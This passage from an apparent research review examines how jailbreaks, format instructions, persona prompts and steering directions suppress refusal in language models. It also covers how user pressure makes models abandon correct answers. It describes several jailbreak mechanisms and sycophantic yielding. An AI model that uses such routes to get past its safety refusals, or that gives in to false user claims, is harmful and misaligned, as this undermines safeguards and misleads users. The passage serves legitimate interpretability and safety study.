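Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. The test supports this less well, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a natural way to refuse. The direction could keep the answer about the cake at "No" by promoting that word, whatever the model's judgment. One of the researchers acknowledged in an online discussion that steering can produce mixed outputs, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining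 to answer. Repeating the test with the two answer words swapped would help separate a change in judgment from a preference for "No".

The harmfulness signal also persisted under some changes that weakened refusal. For some jailbreak prompts, activations still fell on the harmful side at the last instruction token, although they leaned toward acceptance at the last prompt token. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the signal. In Qwen2, a detector based on the signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text.

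### Both signals during the reply

Harm can become clearer once a model starts writing, so *HARC* tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals from the prompt into the reply, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the reply, the researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same requests. Using the same requests should largely cancel their topics out of the refusal direction.

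They then measured successful jailbreaks of three classes. The table shows the results for Llama at layer 27.

| Class of prompt | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Request with a persona for the model | High | Low | High |
| Reworded request | Below zero | High | High |
| Request presented as code | Low | Low | Weaker |
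| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The persona prompts fit the pattern of recognizing harm without refusing. Requests presented as code seem not to register as harmful until the model is answering them. The reworded requests are an exception to the researchers' general conclusion that successful jailbreaks suppress refusal in the prompt, because the model complied despite a high refusal reading. In Qwen, persona prompts and reworded requests had moderate to high readings on both the harm and refusal directions. Another pull may have outweighed refusal in these cases, but the researchers did not check whether removing the refusal signal made compliance more likely.

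The harm and refusal signals were both strong after the model had begun to comply with persona prompts and reworded requests. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to redirect a reply already under way. However, a model can sometimes still refuse partway through a reply, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in its answer about the bomb.

The readings may overstate how much refusal returns. The researchers plotted each class at the token where its signal was strongest, which favors high values. The reply's harmfulness and refusal directions also overlap, with a cosine of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen at layer 27. Even with no refusal signal, a harmfulness signal of strength 3 would produce a reading along the refusal direction of about 0.8 in Llama and 2.1 in Qwen. The evidence that refusal returns separately is therefore better in Llama.

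The researchers also trained models to produce the two signals together. If *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub> are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss penalizes either cosine for falling below a margin *m* on harmful prompts and for being positive on harmless ones. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to preserve its behavior on harmless requests.

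| Llama-3.1-8B | Average success of four jailbreak methods | Harmless test prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43% | 11% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 16% | 24% |
| HARC | 9% | 3.5% |

For requests presented as code, the success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. The researchers attribute this small drop to the weak readings for such prompts, which gave the training little to amplify. The loss raises the two cosines separately, so the overall improvement does not prove that recognizing harm now triggers refusal. About 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo the protection.

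### When recognition becomes a pull

A judgment that a request is harmful counts as a pull toward refusing only if it makes refusal more likely. It can have this effect, since adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests, but the effect depends on later parts of the network. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that after the attention heads that normally produce refusals were disabled, adding a harm-recognition direction with a scaling factor of up to 20 did not increase refusals.

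*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a smaller intervention in a model that adjusts how much computation each token receives. At the last prompt token, a probe detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.946 by layer 16. Changing one later routing decision could still reverse whether the model refused, though many other refusals did not change. The experimenters also copied an activation from a harmful request into a harmless one about repairing software. The reply began like a refusal but went on to explain the repairs, so a stronger tendency to refuse need not displace the original task.

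Recognition and refusal can also vary separately without any intervention. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that refused unevenly across languages, even though its harmfulness directions were similar in English and several Indian languages, with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. At every layer, the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Recognition could still influence refusal, because a component can read information along one direction and write its output along another.

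In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B by swapping activity along moral directions between the requests in 42 matched pairs. As the swap covered more moral content, it had a larger effect on the model's judgments of right and wrong, but its effect on refusal leveled off at about what swapping a single harm direction achieved. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content.

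A harmful answer is weak evidence that two pulls were competing, because the model may encode the harm while having little tendency to refuse at the last prompt token, where it predicts the first word of its answer. Persona prompts in Llama may fit neither of Wei and colleagues' two explanations of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, because the harmfulness reading is high but the refusal reading is low.

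A low refusal reading can have different causes. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string of text that stops a model from refusing, in the small model Qwen 1.8B. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request, and their contributions fell sharply, so the pull toward refusing largely failed to form. In Yin and colleagues' reasoning models, some heads still supported refusal, but others canceled their effect. The total at the last token would be low in both cases, so detecting a pull toward refusal that other heads have canceled requires measuring the heads' contributions separately.

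## How added instructions weaken refusal

Even an instruction unrelated to safety can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. For example, if the help-desk company added a rule about how to format replies, the model might become easier to misuse. The pull toward following the rule could outweigh the pull toward refusing, or it could keep that pull from forming.

### Neutral instructions and a moving refusal direction

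*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that adding neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers used differences in mean activations to compute directions for refusal, harm and instructions. These directions contained partly overlapping information about harm and instructions.

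The experimenters then tried to restore refusal by steering. When the prompt contained neutral instructions, a refusal vector computed from prompts without instructions was not enough. Vectors related to instructions but not to refusal did restore refusal.

The paper found evidence that neutral instructions shift the geometry of refusal, which could explain why the first vector failed. That vector should have worked if refusal always depended on one fixed direction. Suppose that with instructions in the prompt, later layers respond to a direction that has a cosine of 0.2 with the original one. Adding 5 units along the original direction would then add only 1 unit along the direction those layers respond to.

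The direction might also stay the same while the rival pull grows too strong for the added vector to overcome. The success of the instruction-related vectors fits both explanations, because they could have weakened a pull that was outweighing refusal or removed something that was suppressing refusal.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a refusal direction moves in a related setting. They gave five models harmful requests, first as ordinary chat and then with software tools available and wording that called for using them. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts separately for each setting. They also reset each activation's value along the chat direction to its value in the matching chat prompt.

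| Model | Cosine between chat and tool directions | Reading along chat direction when tools are available | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | Lower | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | Lower | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | Lower | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.39 | Lower | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | No clear change | 13% |

The direction moved most in Llama, where restoring the reading helped least, as the moving-direction explanation predicts. But restoring the reading also prevented few unsafe calls in Mistral and Qwen, where the direction moved much less. Gemma's 90% is based on a small number of unsafe calls, and nearly all of the improvement came from the model making no call at all. In every model, at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe, so the direction mainly affected whether the model used a tool.

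The chat direction may not represent refusal equally well in all five models. Removing the direction lowered refusal in three of them but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, the chat direction could also partly represent harm.

There is also evidence for a more stable direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounts for refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while the directions for mistaken refusals vary by task. Removing the shared direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. However, the paper counts refusals to translate or analyze harmful text as mistakes, so the evidence for a stable direction comes mainly from direct requests and rewording tasks, and it may not hold when a prompt adds other instructions.

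### Blocking refusal late in the network

A model can represent a pull toward compliance along a different direction from refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant" direction from the contrast between prompts that told a model to be compliant and prompts that told it the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so adding it would directly cancel little of the activation along the refusal direction. Yet adding it at layer 20 almost eliminated refusals on 313 harmful requests.

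| Intervention in Llama-3.1-8B | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Add the compliant direction at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Same, and add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Same, but add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Same, but add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Add the compliant direction at layer 20 and remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Same, but remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% |
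| Same, but remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the compliant direction blocks the expression of refusal, not its earlier computation. They emphasize that removing the direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, but this only undoes the addition at the same layer. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the altered activation by then, and the model still refused most requests once the direction was removed. The information needed for refusal had therefore survived at least to layer 22.

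Simple addition does not explain the whole table. The residual stream carries a vector forward, so adding refusal at layer 14 should have helped about as much as adding it at layer 22, but it helped less. A later component may have blocked it, but the early addition may also have caused a separate problem, because those replies contained almost no harmful detail either. With only the compliant direction added, 56% of replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the drop in refusals does not mean that the model gave useful harmful answers. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusal fell from 69% to 32% and rose back to 76% when the researchers removed the compliant direction at layer 22.

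A training experiment also suggests that eagerness to please and refusal are not opposite ends of one scale. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) limited how much sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, three Qwen3.5 models learned from sycophantic examples. The largest model was 62% less sycophantic than after ordinary training on the same examples, but it refused only 2.1% more direct harmful requests, in relative terms. The smallest model refused fewer. With added text urging compliance, a selected version of the largest model refused 41% more often than the ordinarily trained one. The pull toward pleasing the user may weaken refusal mainly when the prompt activates that pull.

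### Answering with a single letter

An instruction about answer format can leave no room for a refusal. Safety researchers often measure a model's hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compares these questions with open-ended versions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models repeatedly refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score can therefore measure what a model knows without showing whether it would refuse the same question in open-ended form.

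The researchers measured refusal by the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I". This word began 99.5% of its refusals of the open-ended questions and 1.7% of its other replies. They then varied the multiple-choice prompt, using questions that Llama refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts and answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

Demanding that the model reply with the letter of an answer choice had much more effect than the choices themselves. Without this demand, the refusal measure was about 0.5. Adding it cut the measure to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Placing the demand in the system prompt or the user's message made no clear difference. Telling the model only that it faced a multiple-choice question left the refusal measure between 0.34 and 0.52.

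Epifantsev and colleagues next looked for signs of suppression inside Llama. At layer 11, the cosine between the activation and a refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions, 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and about 0.03 on average for harmless prompts. In the multiple-choice version, a tuned lens showed the correct letter becoming likely between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended version, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11.

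The lens result is weak evidence that no pull toward refusal formed. The researchers trained one lens on multiple-choice prompts and another on open-ended prompts. The model almost always answered multiple-choice prompts with a letter, so the lens trained on them could have learned to favor letters even when the activation still contained some support for refusing.

To test causation, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that added most to the logits of the four answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal measure rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The researchers take these results as direct evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusing.

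The result supports competition, but the probability of "I" could rise to 5% without any change in the pull toward refusing. For example, if the four letters start with 98% of the probability and "I" with 0.75%, lowering all four letters' logits by 2 would raise "I" to 4.9% and reduce the correct letter from 77% to 68%, close to the observed changes. The heads could therefore be outweighing a weak refusal instead of suppressing it. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether disabling the heads also raises the logit of "I" relative to unrelated words.

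The recovery also leaves most of the original effect unexplained. The model still favored a letter by a wide margin, and its refusal measure remained far below the 0.5 it reached without the format instruction. The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they cannot have caused the low refusal reading at layer 11. The format instruction may first keep much of the pull toward refusal from forming, and the later heads may then outweigh what is left. Other letter-selecting components could also have compensated for the disabled heads.

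Even the small recovery may include replies that aren't refusals. The researchers checked what an opening "I" meant in open-ended replies, but a model with disabled heads could begin a multiple-choice answer with "I think".

In Qwen3-8B, demanding a letter answer had a similar effect on the output, but disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal. The letter answer was also much harder to disrupt. The difference along the refusal direction was weak and based on only 67 refused questions. The causal evidence for competition between answering and refusing therefore comes only from Llama.

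### Safety features that other features hold down

Sparse autoencoders can show more directly whether the pull toward refusal weakens. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treated features that affected refusal across all kinds of harm as refusal features, and those specific to one kind as harm features. They then compared adversarially worded requests with plainer versions that the same model refused.

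| Drop in activation under adversarial wording | Refusal features, model complied | Harm features, model complied | Refusal features, model refused | Harm features, model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | 49% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, refusal features weakened much more than harm features when the model complied, which fits the separation between recognizing harm and refusing. Harm features still affect refusal features, since reversing the harm features' activity reduced refusal features by about half in both models, much more than reversing random features did. Weaker harm features might therefore explain part of the loss of refusal in Gemma.

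*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports an even more consistent drop in Llama-3.1-8B. The top 25 features its method selected were all weaker in jailbreak prompts, and only six were active on any jailbreak prompt used for training.

A feature can be inactive because other features suppress it or because nothing in the prompt supports it. Suppose a feature activates only when its input exceeds 1. If nothing in the prompt supports it, its input is 0. If the request contributes 5 and other features contribute −4.5, its input is 0.5. The feature's activation is zero in both cases, so neither a probe trained on feature activations nor a method that attributes the output to active features can distinguish them. Deleting the feature would have no effect in either case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to examine what feeds into the feature.

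Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, did this with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes from its input. About 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt. To find those that matter for refusal, Swain and Dutta score each feature *f* by

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_{\alpha}(f) \cdot z_{\gamma}(f) \cdot \text{SC}(f)$$

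CAP stands for "counterfactual activation potential". The drive, α, measures how closely the residual stream matches the direction that the feature reads. The suppression, γ, is the total negative influence from other active features:

$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, a_s$$

Here *a*<sub>s</sub> is the average activation of suppressing feature *s*, and *w* is the strength of its negative connection to *f*. A connection is negative when one feature's output points against the direction the other reads. The *z* terms give drive and suppression in standard deviations above or below the average for the features being compared. SC, or safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the feature to zero on prompts where it is active.

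The score multiplies drive, suppression and criticality. It is meant to be high only when all three are high, but two negative values also give a positive product. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was 0.72 standard deviations below average in drive and 0.68 below in suppression. With a criticality of 0.72, it scored 0.35, the fifth highest in that model. Drive and suppression also overlap, because the residual stream used to measure drive already contains the suppressors' output.

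Swain and Dutta applied the method to five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, they selected 50 features that were consistently more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. Setting the most influential feature to zero turned 82.5% of tested refusals into compliance.

Swain and Dutta next used an automated attack to reword refused requests until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features tested lost 18% to 60% of their activation, while the suppression acting on them rose to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its earlier level. The suppressors were other active features, which need not represent anything harmful. Swain and Dutta suggest that storytelling features could be suppressors when a request is presented as fiction, but they identified suppressors by their connections, not by their meaning.

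Rewording a prompt changes many things at once, so the researchers kept the prompt fixed in the causal test. They took requests that the model had refused and amplified only the suppressors of a safety feature.

| Intervention | Change in the safety feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 4 | −35% | 18% |
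| Suppressors multiplied by 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features from the same layers multiplied by 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is better evidence for suppression than a drop in activation alone, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the safety feature weakened in response. Multiplying the suppressors by 8 is more than the increase seen in the reworded requests to Qwen3-8B, but even doubling them had an effect. The suppressors also connect to many other features, so some of the added compliance may have come through those instead of the safety feature.

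The inputs to these features also contained information that their activations did not. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe using the three parts of the score for 50 features distinguished refused harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a probe using the same features' activations.

Reversing the suppression was much less effective. When the researchers returned one safety feature to its original activation on reworded requests, Gemma-2-2B refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Weakening the suppressors also rarely restored refusal. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features, so it can fail when one is lost and usually doesn't return when only one is restored. The pull toward complying might also have grown strong enough to outweigh a partly restored refusal. Restoring several safety features at once, without changing anything else, would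 help separate these explanations.

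## User pressure against what the model knows

Suppose a user tells the help-desk model that pressing Ctrl+Z ends a running Python program on Linux. Ctrl+Z only pauses the program, and the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. If the model agrees with the user, the correct answer may still be active but outweighed, or the user's claim may have suppressed it or kept it from forming.

### A false opinion before the question

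Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of user pressure in *When Truth Is Overridden*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. Seven models, mostly around 7 billion parameters, picked the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that a model would have gotten wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the models gave up an answer they knew.

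The researchers then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they converted the logits *z* of the four options into scores:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{z_x - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

The option with the lowest logit scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 1. Through layer 10, the correct answer and the user's answer had similar scores, with or without the opinion. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer scored clearly higher in the runs with an opinion.

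In Wang and colleagues' curves, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer when the prompt contained a user's opinion. They remark that the opinion seems to prevent a preference for the correct answer from emerging, which would be early selection. However, they also describe the result as user opinions overriding learned knowledge, which suggests that the preference forms and then loses.

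The score can't settle the matter, because the formula rescales it separately at every layer. In this invented example, the last two cases are very different but have the same scores:

| Case | Logits: correct, user's, each other option | Score of correct answer | Score of user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer outweighed | 4, 8, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct answer weakened | 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

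Comparing each answer's logit with those of the two unrelated options would distinguish these cases.

The researchers also measured how much the opinion changed the whole next-token distribution at each layer, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In Llama, the divergence became large only around layer 23, so they propose that the preference shifts first and a deeper change in the representation follows. The delay could also come from the measure. If the opinion changes the odds between two letters from 80:20 to 20:80, the divergence is 0.83 when those letters hold all the probability, but only 0.008 when they hold 1% of it, as they might at layer 19.

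Finally, they patched activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting the activation from the run without the opinion cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47%. But they patched at layer 32, Llama's last, so the patch just copied the other run's nearly finished answer. Llama agreed with first-person opinions 46% to 49% of the time in the study's other tests, so 47% is about what copying the answer would produce.

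### How an opinion reaches the answer

Patching at earlier layers is more informative. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. They also wrote a version with no user opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one swapped letters. The letter the model chooses changes in this version too, but only because the model correctly follows the new labels. Comparing the two cases separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter.

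The researchers copied the last token's activation from the plain prompt into the prompt with exchanged letters and the prompt with an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, this patch had almost no effect on the exchanged-letter prompt before layer 17, where the logit lens also began to show a clear answer. On the opinion prompt, the patch began to restore the original answer around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reached the last token several layers before the model chose a letter.

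A small group of early attention heads carried much of this information. Probes could recover the user's answer from these heads' outputs, but little about the correct answer. Disabling a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

The heads also seem to respond to the content of the opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads remained in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by writing "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of "hydrogen". The overlap was equally high for free-form questions and for conversations where the user objected to a correct first answer.

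*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) suggests that the attention heads that select an option mostly copy whichever one they attend to, and that persuasive text redirects their attention. If so, the correct option may contribute little at the last token, even though the network has represented it where it appears in the prompt. This fits early selection at the last token, much as a false statement about a named landmark can stop the network from recalling where the landmark is.

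Users can also apply pressure without naming another answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the heads specific to this kind of pushback carried the model's original correct answer just before the model abandoned it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, like the GPT-2 heads that lowered the logit of "Google" in the iPhone prompts. The correct answer was therefore still encoded, but the heads might have copied it from earlier in the conversation, where the model had written it.

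### Agreeing with true and false claims

If a model still encodes the truth when it agrees with a false claim, its internal representations should differ from those it has when it agrees with a true one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases using simple facts and arithmetic, keeping only items that the model reliably answered correctly when the prompt contained no claim. In one example, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the reply either repeats the claim or corrects it.

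They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but only 0.07 by layer 25. The directions partly realigned after layer 30. Four other models showed a similar pattern. A direction for excessive praise was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions throughout.

Steering was also selective. Averaged across layers, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and no other measured behavior by more than about 1 point. Subtracting the direction for true agreement reduced true agreement and had little effect on false agreement. The researchers conclude that the behaviors have distinct, independently controllable representations.

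A simpler arrangement could produce the same results. Suppose the network has one direction *g* for whether the reply agrees with the user, and a perpendicular direction *t* for whether the reply is true. Relative to the overall average, the activations would be

| | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with user | *g* + *t* | *g* − *t* |
| Disagrees with user | −*g* + *t* | −*g* − *t* |

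With equal numbers of each kind, the difference-in-means directions for true and false agreement are proportional to *g* + *t* and *g* − *t*. Their cosine is

$$\cos = \frac{\|g\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 then means *t* is about 7% as long as *g*, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is about 93% as long. The two directions can become almost perpendicular even though both kinds of agreement still share the agreement signal.

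Selective steering can also follow from this. When the user's claim is true, the model chooses between *g* + *t* and −*g* − *t*. If *g* and *t* are equally long, adding *g* − *t* favors neither, because the push toward agreeing cancels the push toward a false reply. When the claim is false, the choice is between *g* − *t* and −*g* + *t*, and the same addition favors agreement. This is an approximation, since the published cosines compare the main directions across nine datasets, but it shows that selective steering does not require separate mechanisms.

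On either account, the network must encode whether the reply is true. But the researchers wrote the replies in the main datasets, and without steering, the model agreed with false claims almost 0% of the time. These activations therefore come from a model reading a false agreement, so they don't show whether correctness stays encoded when a model itself gives in to a user.

They also took the readings at the token that ends the reply, after the model had written its answer. In a check on Llama-3.3-70B, the average AUC was 0.98 at that token but only 0.62 two tokens earlier. The experiment shows that a model can register that a completed reply is false, but not whether any such signal opposed the reply before the model wrote it.

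Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on harder questions, where it agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering. Strong steering lowered that rate only to 45.3% in one direction and raised it only to 52.7% in the other. They did not check whether the model knew the answers to these questions.

### Truth probes while the model yields

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) looked for the correct answer in runs where the model gives in. They added a false hint to medical licensing questions, such as a statement that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. They trained probes to identify the correct letter in runs without a hint, then applied them without retraining to runs with one. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell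 from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

The results could also be explained equally well by the probe having learned to detect the letter the model was about to give, since on these questions that was also the correct letter in the runs without a hint. When the model switches to B, such a probe outputs B and is almost always wrong, even if the correct answer remains elsewhere in the activation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises this problem for truth probes in general and recommends training them on both truthful and deceptive contexts, so that the truth and the model's output don't always match.

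The hint came after the question, so it could not change the activations at the question's tokens, and whatever the network had computed there was still available. In one case about a diabetic patient, Gemma's written reasoning correctly derived low bicarbonate both with and without the hint, but with the hint the model chose an option that listed high bicarbonate.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it answered confidently and correctly without pressure. When a user flatly asserted a wrong answer, the model switched to an incorrect answer on 44% of them and stayed correct on 56%. Yet a probe of this kind, trained on runs without pressure, found the correct letter only 35.5% of the time at the last layer, so it missed the correct answer on many questions where the model still gave it.

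Their evidence for suppression is better, although it concerns pressure from other models. The prompt contained arguments from three models for the same wrong answer. The researchers took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that this pressure had changed most and reset them to their average values from runs without pressure. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other two wrong options.

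If the correct answer had kept most of its strength and only been outweighed, it should have gained most of that probability. Restoring only the features that the pressure had weakened accounted for 15.6 of the 21.9 points, and resetting only those it had strengthened did almost nothing. Both results are consistent with suppression, but changing 100 features at once could also have disrupted the model enough to spread probability across all the options.

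Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for coexistence. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey looked for the attention heads whose output differed most between true and false user opinions. A median of 67% of them were also among the heads that best distinguished true from false statements when no user was involved. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. (In Qwen3-8B, that accuracy was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false task.)

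The jump to 81% is good evidence that these heads contribute a pull against agreeing, but it came from prompts on which Gemma had previously resisted the user. Where Gemma already agreed, silencing the heads could not raise the agreement rate, so the rate doesn't show whether the opposing pull was active there. A better test would be to measure the change in the margin only on prompts where Gemma already agreed.

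Pandey also compared two versions of Llama 70B that differ in their later training. The newer one was about ten times less sycophantic but still had the shared heads. The later training may therefore have changed the balance between the pulls without changing which heads detect the error.

Probes trained on ordinary statements may not transfer to sycophantic lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that truth probes generalized well across most domains but failed on this one. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well, so the activations did contain a common truth signal. Chat training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds of truth.

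Some probes predict whether the model will yield, as in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), so they detect an outcome signal. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicts, at the end of each sentence, how strongly a reasoning model leans toward the correct answer or the user's. For the models reported, the predictions explained 48% to 74% of the variation in this lean. Like other measures of a margin, they give the difference in strength between the two answers but not the strength of either one.

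Researchers can also test whether a model recovers the correct answer after giving it up. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) pressed five reasoning models to change their correct answers to questions about images. The average rate at which a model adopted the user's wrong answer in a single turn ranged from 17% (Gemini-3-Flash-Preview) to 60% (Mistral-Small-4). On a set of visual math problems, giving each model back its own reasoning from before the pressure corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers.

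The final answer therefore depends heavily on the written reasoning, but the restored text may have led the model directly to the answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests whether models can return to a correct answer after adopting a false one, and it likewise cautions that such recovery doesn't identify an internal representation of the fact.

### Claimed expertise and other kinds of pressure

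Studies disagree about whether a claim of expertise adds to the pressure. Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, and this changed no model's agreement rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. The three levels also overlapped in a plot of the main directions of variation at Llama's last layer, and the researchers conclude that models don't encode expertise. But such a plot shows only the largest differences, so it could miss a weaker signal.

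In the medical experiment by Joswin and colleagues, a false hint from a physician sharply reduced accuracy on questions that the models answered correctly without a hint. Accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and had the user claim expertise, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question and attributed it to someone else. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Position could therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. It cannot by itself explain the gap between the student and the physician, because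 their hints appeared in the same place.

Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the physician's hint. For each question, they subtracted the activation without the hint from the activation with it, then added the difference to a run without the hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers, but adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%. They conclude that there is no general direction for deferring to experts. The differences for individual questions may have worked because they contained information about the hinted letter. Averaging would largely cancel that information, since the letter varied between questions.

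The wording and source of the pressure also affect how often models give in. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced about 13.6 points more agreement than "they believe". In experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo, the user's message included arguments from four other models. Llama switched its answer 12.75% of the time when three of the four supported a wrong answer, and 80.25% of the time when all four did. With three of four, the rate rose to 60.25% when the same arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier messages.

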